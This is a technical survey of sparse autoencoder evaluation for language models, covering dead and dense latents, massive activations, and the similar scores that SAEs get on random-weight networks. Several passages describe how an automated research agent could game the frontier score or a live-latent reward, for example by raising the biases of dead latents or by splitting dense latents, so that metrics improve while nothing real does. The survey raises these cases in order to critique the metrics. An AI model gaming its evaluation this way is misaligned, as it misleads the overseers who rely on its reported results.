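The number of latents counted as dead depends on the sample size. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses 100,000 held-out inputs. If a latent for a rare concept fires at random on one in a million tokens, the chance that it never fires is 90 percent over 100,000 tokens but only about 0.005 percent over 10 million, so the smaller sample would usually count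 this working latent as dead. This may not matter for the SAEs that Simon et al. studied, since their dead-latent counts levelled off by about 100,000 inputs. It matters more for dictionaries with millions of latents, many of which should represent rare concepts.

Early results suggested that the share of dead latents grows with an SAE's width. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, about 2 percent of latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35 percent at 4 million and 65 percent at 34 million. The largest SAE still had the most live latents, about 12 million. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents were dead in SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 Small. With two countermeasures, only 7 percent were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents.

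Recent measurements vary just as widely. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs of the same design on many networks and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72 percent on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. On the protein model ESM3, 20 to 80 percent were dead, depending on the layer. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports 80 to 88 percent for TopK SAEs trained without countermeasures on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents each. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* never recorded more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384 in SAEs trained with one countermeasure.

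### Why dead latents stay dead

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error, and let latent $i$ have encoder direction $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$. While the latent is firing, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(e \cdot d_i)\, x$$

When a latent is silent, the gradients for its decoder and encoder weights are both zero. The decoder gradient is zero because the latent's activation $f_i$ is zero, and the encoder gradient is zero because a small change to the encoder weights $w_i$ leaves the latent silent. A latent that is silent on every input therefore gets no training signal, and it can become active again only if other weights change.

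Simon and colleagues found that many latents are dead before training starts. Write $\mu$ for the average activation vector. With all biases at zero, the encoder output for latent $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. If it is very negative, no input can bring the output above zero. If it is slightly positive, the latent can still die in a TopK SAE, because other latents with larger constant terms can take all $k$ places. The problem is worst in networks where a few coordinates have large, nearly constant values.

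To measure this, Simon and colleagues define $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For random encoder directions and roughly normal data, the shares of latents that are dead at the start are

$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

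Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs, and $t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ for an SAE with $n$ latents. For AlphaFold3, where $\gamma$ is about 15, the formulas predict that an SAE with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$ has 39 percent of latents that never get above zero and 98 percent that never make the top 64. Simon and colleagues measured 98 percent dead at the start of training. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents that never get above zero and 0.89 for latents that never make the top $k$.

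Training revives the two kinds at very different speeds. In experiments on synthetic data, latents that were above zero but outside the top $k$ revived fairly quickly, as the live latents reduced their own activations. Latents below zero could revive only after the SAE's bias learned $\mu$ and canceled the constant term. The bias learns slowly because the live latents reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have trained the bias. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps.

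### Width, sparsity and learning rate

The formula for TopK SAEs also predicts that a larger share of latents is dead at the start of training when $k$ is smaller or the SAE is wider. For a $\gamma$ of 4, it predicts that 91 percent are dead with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$. Raising $k$ to 256 lowers this to 79 percent, and widening the SAE to 131,072 latents raises it to 99 percent.

Trained SAEs often have more dead latents when they are sparser. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings for medical search and found that 29 percent of latents were dead at $k = 64$, 14 percent at 128 and 4 percent at 256. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dead latents took much longer to revive in sparser SAEs, especially wide ones.

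A higher L0 doesn't always mean fewer dead latents. On the small language model Pythia 70M, Chaudhry and colleagues' TopK SAEs had 2 percent dead latents at an L0 of 16 and 14 percent at 32. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger increase among public SAEs evaluated on Pythia 160M. A TopK SAE with 4,096 latents had almost none dead at an L0 of 160, but a similar one had 77 percent dead at an L0 of 640. The model's activation vectors have only 768 dimensions, so an SAE that may use 640 latents at once can reconstruct nearly everything with the 950 or so that remain alive.

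A high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can also kill latents during training, even if all of them were alive at the start. Gao and colleagues noticed informally that lowering the learning rate reduced the number of dead latents.

### Remedies and their effect on reconstruction

The oldest remedy is resampling. Bricken and colleagues periodically paused training to replace each dead latent's weights with new ones that pointed toward inputs the SAE reconstructed badly. After further training, the new latents should lower the error on those inputs. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training their L1 SAEs on GPT-2. These SAEs had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs but reconstructed worse, so something other than dead latents must explain the gap. The shrinking effect of the L1 penalty is a likely candidate.

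Tied initialization starts each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. When a latent first fires, the input already contains some of its decoder direction, so adding that direction is more likely to reduce the error. Gao and colleagues found that this initialization substantially improved reconstruction and reduced the number of dead latents.

Their other countermeasure is an auxiliary loss, often called AuxK, that trains dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones. On each input, the SAE takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them. If $A$ is this set and $z_i$ are the outputs, the auxiliary loss is

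$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \Big\| (x - \hat{x}) - \sum_{i \in A} z_i\, d_i \Big\|^2$$

Training then minimizes $\mathcal{L} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. This increases compute by about 10 percent. The dead latents contribute nothing to $\hat{x}$, so they improve the reconstruction only after they start firing normally. Gao and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss removed almost all dead latents by the end of training, and that leaving out both countermeasures made reconstruction substantially worse. In *Explanations that Transfer*, the auxiliary loss cut the number of dead latents at $k = 64$ from 2,713 to 38.

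In the usual version of the auxiliary loss, the outputs $z_i$ pass through a ReLU first, so a latent stuck below zero still gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that the loss mainly keeps latents close to zero from dying and does little for those that started far below it. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) lets some negative values through in the auxiliary loss, which gives these latents a gradient too.

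Simon and colleagues' remedy is to start the SAE's bias at the centre of the data, which removes the constant term from the beginning. Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had already done this, but many later SAEs were trained without it. In one ESM3 layer, about 75 percent of latents were dead by the end of training without countermeasures, compared with about 25 percent with the auxiliary loss and near zero with centring. On synthetic data with a $\gamma$ of 40, centring also cut the reconstruction error by a factor of about ten. Centring is not enough when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of the 4,096 directions hold 99 percent of the variance, and 58 percent of latents were still dead after training. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction eliminated the dead latents that this imbalance caused at the start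 of training.

Matryoshka SAEs need a different auxiliary loss. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs lose quality at low L0, apparently because many latents die. The standard auxiliary loss trains every dead latent on the error of the full SAE. But a latent in the first group of 128 has to help reconstruct the input without the later latents, so the error it should reduce is much larger than the full SAE's error. Computing a separate auxiliary loss for each group gave fewer dead latents and better F1, especially at low L0, but some latents still died. Dead latents may also explain why stronger correlations between features did not raise explained variance for Matryoshka SAEs as they did for other designs.

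### Live latents that represent nothing

A latent counts as alive if it fires at all, so an SAE can have no dead latents without having found any features. For example, an SAE might have 10,000 latents pointing in random directions in a 768-dimensional space and keep only the largest latent on each input. If the inputs are pure noise, each latent fires on about one in 10,000 of them, so none is dead over 10 million inputs. The SAE even explains some of the variance, because the best of its 10,000 directions captures about 2 percent of a noise vector's squared length, compared with an average of 0.13 percent (1/768) for a single random direction. Testing on new data would not expose the problem, because the SAE would again select the direction that best fits each input.

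The auxiliary loss could produce latents like these, since it trains dead latents on whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which may include noise. Gao and colleagues note that firing once in 10 million tokens is in a sense the minimum frequency for their latents, because any that fire less often receive the auxiliary loss. A latent could therefore alternate between dead and alive without learning a feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw something similar in their BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, where the latents they counted as dead still fired occasionally. They took this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

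Their benchmark also shows that a low dead count is weak evidence of quality. Matching Pursuit SAEs never had dead latents but had poor F1, while Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 despite having the most trouble with dead latents.

On real data, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts had an SAE latent that tracked them with an F1 above 0.7. At a width of 8,192, centring the data raised the number from 73 to 127, and a centred SAE with only 2,048 latents reached 100. Rescaling each activation vector separately instead reduced the share of dead latents from about 75 to 20 percent, but the SAE then captured fewer concepts. Reducing the number of dead latents can therefore improve or worsen the dictionary, depending on the method.

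### What the score does with dead latents

At a fixed width and L0, dead latents usually worsen the frontier score, because live latents in their place could reduce the error. As a rough guide to the size of the effect, the squared error of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs fell by about 10 percent each time the width doubled. If dead latents simply make an SAE narrower, losing half its latents would lower an explained variance of 0.80 to about 0.78. Losing 5 percent would lower it by only 0.0015, which an agent could easily mistake for noise between runs. An agent that can choose the width has even less reason to prevent dead latents, since it can make up for them by widening the SAE.

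The penalty also applies only when other things are equal. Chaudhry and colleagues compared TopK with a design called AEN, which gives each latent its own L1 penalty and adds a penalty on squared activations. These are their results on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Target L0 | TopK: dead latents | TopK: explained variance | AEN: dead latents | AEN: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.0% | 0.505 | 55.4% | 0.199 |
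| 64 | 80.2% | 0.580 | 45.0% | 0.400 |
| 128 | 80.3% | 0.656 | 39.3% | 0.469 |

At an L0 of about 32, TopK explained two and a half times as much variance with about a quarter as many live latents. An agent guided by the frontier score would choose TopK at every level and accept the dead latents, which isn't clearly a mistake. Some of the live TopK latents were almost exact duplicates, but Chaudhry and colleagues did not test whether either set was easier for people to interpret. They also trained TopK without the auxiliary loss, which would probably have revived many of its latents.

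Optimizing the score therefore mostly helps reduce dead latents. Tied initialization, centring and the auxiliary loss can all raise the score, so an agent should find them worthwhile when many latents are dead. But the score doesn't specifically reward revived latents for representing new features, and they may end up splitting or absorbing old ones. Dead latents are also among the less harmful failures, because anyone can count them and delete them without changing the SAE's output on the sample.

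Rewarding the agent directly for live latents would be riskier. Yin and colleagues report the share of live latents as one of five measures of an SAE, with higher being better. If this share were the reward, the agent could raise it to 100 percent by deleting the dead latents, which would improve nothing. Fixing the width prevents this, but the agent could instead raise the biases of the dead latents until each fires on about one token in a million. Nearly all of them would then count as alive over 10 million tokens, and 10,000 of them would add only 0.01 to L0. The explained variance would hardly change, so checking the frontier score as well would not detect the problem.

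## Dense latents: units that fire on much of the input

A dense latent fires on a large share of all inputs, often defined as more than a tenth. Dense latents are hard to interpret because such a large share of text rarely has an obvious theme. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists latents that fire on more than 90 percent of tokens, including one that is labeled as responding to mentions of climate change and its impacts but fires on over 96 percent of tokens.

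L0 does not reveal dense latents because it is only the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. For example, an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50 might have 20 latents that each fire on half of all tokens. Those 20 contribute 20 × 0.5 = 10 to L0, so about a thousandth of the dictionary produces a fifth of all firings. The other 16,364 latents contribute the remaining 40, which means each fires on 0.24 percent of tokens on average. L0 would also be 50 if all 16,384 latents fired equally often, at about 0.31 percent of tokens each.

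### Why a limit on L0 allows them

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the similarity of the two encoder directions by the similarity of the two decoder directions. A latent's score was its highest product with any other latent. Exact opposites score 1, because both similarities are −1. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens. The pattern appeared in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

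An opposed pair of latents records a single coordinate of the activation vector, with one latent for positive values and one for negative. A sparsity requirement stops an SAE from copying every coordinate this way, but an SAE with an L0 of 50 can still copy ten coordinates using 20 latents, of which at most 10 are active at once.

An L0 penalty does not discourage dense latents. Suppose a latent has a decoder direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others. When it fires at strength $f$, it removes $f^2$ from the squared error and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so firing lowers the loss if $f^2 > \lambda$, no matter how often the latent fires. TopK does not discourage dense latents either, since the same latent can be among the $k$ largest on every input.

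Under an L1 penalty, the same firing adds $\lambda f$ to the loss, so stronger activations are penalized more. If the 20 dense latents in the example fire at an average strength of 10 and the others at 2, the dense ones account for 20 percent of L0 but 56 percent of the L1 penalty. Training can reduce the L1 penalty by moving the constant part of a dense latent's output into the decoder bias, which isn't penalized. The same change lowers an L0 penalty only if the latent stops firing on some inputs. L1 therefore discourages latents that fire both often and strongly.

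### The case for removing them

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train dense latents away. Because a JumpReLU SAE can use almost any sparsity penalty, they added a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency $p_i$. Up to constants, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term begins to dominate. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on half of all tokens costs 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0, six times as much as under the L0 penalty. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand costs only 1 percent more. The researchers kept the linear term because squared frequencies alone would favour latents that all fire about equally often, and the SAE would lose its rare latents too.

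In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty suppressed the dense latents without noticeably changing how often the others fired. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU SAEs, but it still compared favourably with TopK SAEs and with Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

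To see whether the SAEs had become easier to interpret, the researchers used auto-interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict when a latent fires from a written explanation of it. Latents that fired more often scored lower at every level of sparsity. A plain average over latents barely reflects this. If the 20 dense latents in the example scored 0.1 and all the others 0.8, the average would still be 0.80. Weighting each latent by its firing frequency gives 0.66, because the dense latents account for a fifth of all firings. On the weighted measure, the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

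Smith and colleagues were unsure that this was an improvement. Some dense latents might represent something real that nobody has interpreted yet. The penalty might also just split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. With $p_0 = 0.1$, replacing a latent that fires on half of all tokens with ten that each fire on 5 percent lowers the penalty from 3.0 to 0.75. If the ten share the original's decoder direction and no two fire on the same token, L0 and the reconstruction stay the same.

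A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the post about the penalty, similarly objected that if dense latents are the axes of a space the model uses on most tokens, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's features. One of the researchers agreed this was plausible. Another replied that an ad hoc training method is fine if the evaluation measures what people care about, but the commenter doubted that auto-interpretability scores measure that.

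DeepMind has since used a frequency penalty in a major release, *Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. In their SAEs, latents that fired more often were only slightly less interpretable.

### The case for keeping them

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They took an SAE trained on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They repeated the experiment for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The SAEs trained without the dense subspace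 learned almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAEs still learned many. Longer training did not remove dense latents either, since their number levelled off early.

They also sorted the dense latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | sentence and paragraph position mainly before layer 10, text position throughout |
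| Context-binding | the current topic, which differs between texts | mainly middle layers |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | 20% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Meaningful-word | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | mainly early layers |
| Principal-component | the direction of greatest variance | an opposed pair |

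The alphabet class has 21 dense latents at layer 25, so the SAE at that layer must have about 105 in total, which together add at least 10 to its L0.

Some of these latents would look meaningless in a standard interpretability test, because an explanation based on examples from many texts would probably miss what they do. One context-binding pair seemed to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent of a pair, then used a language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best to steering, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

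Researchers at Anthropic examined the ten densest latents in a 30-million-latent cross-layer transcoder, a related model that predicts the outputs of a language model's feedforward layers. They found plausible interpretations for six, including latents for commas, newlines and content words. A comma latent is dense because commas are common. The researchers were surprised to find such latents at all, since a dictionary that large could have split them into rarer ones. These latents did not form opposed pairs.

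### What the experiments can decide

The retraining experiment shows that dense latents depend on a particular part of the activations, but it is weaker evidence that this part means anything. An SAE might learn an opposed pair only because a direction varies a lot on most tokens, in which case removing the direction would also remove the pair. The comparison SAE doesn't rule this out, because the subspace of the non-dense latents probably had much less variance. However, Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents other than the principal-component pair had little of their length in the five directions of greatest variance, so they are not just copies of those directions.

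Interventions on the model give stronger evidence. Some nullspace latents affect entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing their directions from the activations changed entropy much more than removing those of 50 randomly chosen latents. For one opposed pair, the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers froze the model's final normalization, which suggests the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence. But other latents in the same class had almost no effect. The researchers explained fewer than half of all dense latents.

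The DeepMind experiment shows that an SAE can do without dense latents, though its reconstruction is slightly worse. The researchers did not test the new SAEs extensively on tasks such as probing or steering, so the experiment doesn't show whether useful information was lost along with the dense latents.

Both sides could be right, even about the same latent. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained from different seeds find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. If several signals are present on nearly every token, opposed pairs along many different axes can reconstruct them equally well, so training does little to favor the axes that the model uses. The subspace would then be meaningful even though each latent in it is an arbitrary mixture of signals that nobody can interpret. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this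 possibility and suspect that other dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features. Removing those noisy latents would probably do less harm.

Dense latents seem to be unusual in how often they reappear across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that fail to reappear fire less often on average than those that do. A stability score averaged over the whole dictionary would therefore be a poor measure of how stable the dense latents are.

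### Massive activations

In many language models, a few activation coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that, as a result, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers tested lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

An SAE could represent PC1 with one latent, or two if PC1 takes both signs. Instead, the TopK SAEs rebuilt it from 38 to 106 latents that each pointed partly along it and whose components in other directions cancelled out. Almost none of these latents reappeared in runs with a different seed. They are not all dense, since in Llama 3.1 8B they fire almost only on the first token, but an L1 penalty discourages them for a similar reason. If two latents point at an angle $\theta$ on either side of PC1, reconstructing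 a value $a$ takes a total activation of $a/\cos\theta$. At 60 degrees, that is twice what a single aligned latent would need. In a TopK SAE with free slots, the extra activation adds nothing to the loss.

To compare SAE designs, Delisle and Tan measured how much the language model's loss rose when they set each latent to zero. They took the 50 latents with the largest effects and counted how many had a close match in another run:

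| Model | Variance along PC1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56.0% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 97.0% |

L1 does best or nearly best on every model. Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while L0 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent. This is good evidence that the lack of a penalty on large activations causes the problem. Most of Sun and colleagues' evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, where the problem was mild, so their findings may not apply to models with a more dominant PC1.

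The result also makes it harder to use ablation to show that a dense latent matters. When one of the PC1 latents is set to zero, the other latents' contributions outside PC1 no longer cancel, which adds a large error to the reconstruction in an unrelated direction. In four models, removing only the part of each latent's contribution outside PC1 caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage caused by removing the whole latent. A latent can therefore look essential to the language model when it is needed only to cancel other latents' contributions to the SAE's reconstruction. The entropy experiment avoids this problem because it removes directions from the model's activations rather than latents from a reconstruction.

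### How the score treats dense latents

The frontier score can reward dense latents. In the DeepMind experiment, SAEs without them reconstructed slightly worse at the same L0, so an agent choosing by the score would drop the frequency penalty whether the dense latents were real signals, arbitrary mixtures or noise. Karvonen and colleagues note that comparing SAEs by reconstruction at a given sparsity can miss problems such as unreadable high-frequency latents.

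The score is even less informative when one direction dominates the variance. If $w_1$ is the share of variance along PC1 and the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, then

$$1 - \text{EV} \approx (1 - w_1)\, U$$

where $U$ is the unexplained share of the remaining variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B had an explained variance of 0.9996 but left 33 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Even perfect reconstruction of everything else would raise the score by only 0.0004.

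The score can also get worse when reconstruction outside PC1 improves. On the same model, rescaling the activations so that all directions had similar variance reduced the error outside PC1 by 39 percent but raised total error to 2.4 times its previous value. Another remedy, PC1 bypass, removes PC1 from the activations before they enter the SAE and adds it back afterwards. It reduced the error outside PC1 by 38 percent and also lowered total error, but it would improve the score by only about 0.0001. Measuring explained variance outside PC1 would show both improvements.

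Adding a simple penalty to the reward, such as one on the number of latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, would create other problems. An agent could avoid the penalty by replacing a latent that fires on half of all tokens with six that share its direction and each fire on about 8 percent, but the SAE would still represent the same thing. Or the agent could remove the dense latents and lose the signals for position or confidence that some of them carry.

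### Telling real signals from artifacts

An agent would first need the firing frequency of every latent and the share of L0 that comes from dense latents. It should then examine the subspace that the dense latents span together, since each latent may be an arbitrary mixture of directions in it. A subspace that reappears across training seeds is unlikely to be random noise, but any high-variance direction would probably reappear too.

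A better test is to remove the subspace from the language model's activations, separately remove other subspaces with the same variance, and compare the effects on the model's predictions. The agent could also check whether position, part of speech or the model's uncertainty predicts the coordinates within the subspace. For context-binding latents, the agent would have to look for consistent meanings within each text. If the subspace passes these tests but its latents are unreadable, the SAE has probably found a real signal but represented it along the wrong axes, so the agent should look for better axes rather than suppress the latents.

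After adding a frequency penalty, the agent should check whether a probe can still recover the same signals from the reconstruction. It should also look for groups of new latents with nearly identical decoder directions, which would suggest that the penalty only split the original dense latents.

These tests take more time and money than computing explained variance. Sun and colleagues estimate that their experiments need about 30 hours on one GPU, plus less than $20 for the language-model judge. That is too much for every candidate in a search with 20-minute training runs, but an agent could run the tests on a few finalists.

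## Good scores on networks that have learned nothing

An SAE can score well on a network that has learned nothing. When researchers replace a language model's weights with random numbers and train an SAE on the resulting activations, it often reconstructs them about as well as an SAE trained on the original model reconstructs that model's activations, and its latents can look about as easy to explain. High scores on a trained model are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

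### How auto-interpretability scoring works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a widely used way to compute auto-interpretability scores:

1. Run the network and the SAE on about 10 million tokens of text, and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a language model 40 short excerpts on which the latent fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ask it for a brief explanation.
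3. Give the explanation to a second model, along with new excerpts, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.

The last step has two common versions. In detection, the second model is given an unmarked excerpt and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model classifies the marks as correct or incorrect. If the explanation is "fires on the word *papers*", the model should classify a mark on "papers" as correct and a mark on any other word as incorrect.

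Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing is also at least five times cheaper than simulation, an older method in which the second model predicts the latent's strength on every token. However, Paulo and colleagues warn that an explanation can score well on fuzzing if it names the right tokens but leaves out the contexts in which the latent fires.

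A null model, meaning a comparison case that contains nothing learned, is a better baseline than guessing, which would be right half the time. A latent that fires on one word is easy to explain, and such a latent can exist in an untrained network. If the null model scores 0.8, then a score of 0.8 on the real network is little evidence of what training produced.

### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of four variants of the models and a control:

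- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step-0:** the model as it was before training, with its original random weights.
- **Re-randomized including embeddings:** Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained one.
- **Re-randomized excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and the matrix that turns its final activations into predictions.
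- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a new random vector for every token each time it occurs, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ and 64 latents per residual stream dimension. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score them. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that the scoring model rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

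On Pythia 6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained model and the three random variants overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. Explained variance was broadly similar for the trained and random networks, and often far lower for the control. In the larger models, the two re-randomized variants resembled the trained model more than Step-0 did, perhaps because they keep the scale of the trained weights.

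In small models such as Pythia 70M, random networks had lower auto-interpretability scores than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. SAE width may be part of the reason. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs on the 6.9B model had 262,144 latents, about five per token, while those on the 70M model had 32,768, fewer than one per token. The wider SAEs could give each token its own latent even if the network had computed nothing beyond the token's identity.

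Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much data, or changed the width and $k$ on Pythia 160M. They repeated the measurements with several seeds only for the 70M model, so small differences between the curves for larger models may be noise.

Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on Pythia 1B with only two latents per dimension and $k = 4$, a drastic change from the standard SAEs. Explained variance and loss recovered differed clearly between the two kinds of SAE, but the auto-interpretability scores were similar.

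### Why loss recovered is meaningless here

Loss recovered measures how much of a model's ability to predict text remains when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. A random network predicts text badly whatever its activations are, so the SAE has no performance to preserve.

For example, a network that gives every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability has a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.82$. Suppose a random network has a loss of 10.79 normally, 10.82 with zeros and 10.80 with the SAE. Then

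$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{10.80 - 10.82}{10.79 - 10.82} \approx 0.67$$

If the loss with the SAE were 10.83 instead, the result would be −0.33. A difference of 0.03 in the loss, which is very high either way, changes the score by a whole point. Heap and colleagues therefore treat this measure as meaningful only for the trained model. Comparing trained and random networks requires explained variance or another measure that does not depend on the network's predictions.

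### Latents for single tokens

The scores matched, but the latents were different. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens each latent responds to. Let $a_v$ be the latent's total activation on token $v$ across the examples where it fires most strongly, and let $q_v$ be that token's share of the total. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \ln q_v, \qquad q_v = \frac{a_v}{\sum_u a_u}$$

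A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on 20 different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. The paper shows nine latents sampled from random variants of Pythia 6.9B, and each fires on a single token, such as "papers", "tasks", "Fest" or "Stark", in all its top examples. By contrast, a latent from layer 8 of the trained model fires on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

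High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is good. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents fired on many tokens with no pattern. In the random networks, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its explanation tended to score. The trained model also had latents with high entropy and good explanations, which suggests that these latents had a consistent meaning across different words. The average auto-interpretability score doesn't distinguish them from a latent for "papers", which can contribute just as much to the average.

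### Why random networks have sparse structure

Heap and colleagues propose two causes. One is that text already has sparse structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $z$ holds their strengths and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

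$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The layer's output combines the same features as its input, at the same times and strengths, but along new directions. An SAE trained on the output could find those directions even if the layer has learned nothing.

This applies even when the embeddings are random, as long as each token keeps the same embedding. Every occurrence of "papers" then adds the same vector to the residual stream, and the SAE can assign a latent to that vector. The noise control removes this repetition.

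The other proposed cause is that random layers make their inputs sparser. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five present at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network. At the same explained variance, SAEs could represent the structured data much more sparsely than the noise before they went through the network, but only slightly more sparsely afterwards. This suggests that a random network's outputs are fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word embeddings also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network.

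The researchers leave open which cause matters more. Preservation must explain at least part of the auto-interpretability scores. If a random layer creates sparse structure out of noise, that structure has no connection to the text, so no explanation of the text could predict it. Creating such structure could raise explained variance on its own, but not the fuzzing score.

### What the match does and doesn't imply

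If an SAE on a network with no learned features would get about the same auto-interpretability score as an SAE on the trained network, the score is almost no evidence that the SAE has found learned features. This argument is strongest for Pythia 6.9B, where the curves overlap, and weaker for the 70M model, where the trained network scored higher.

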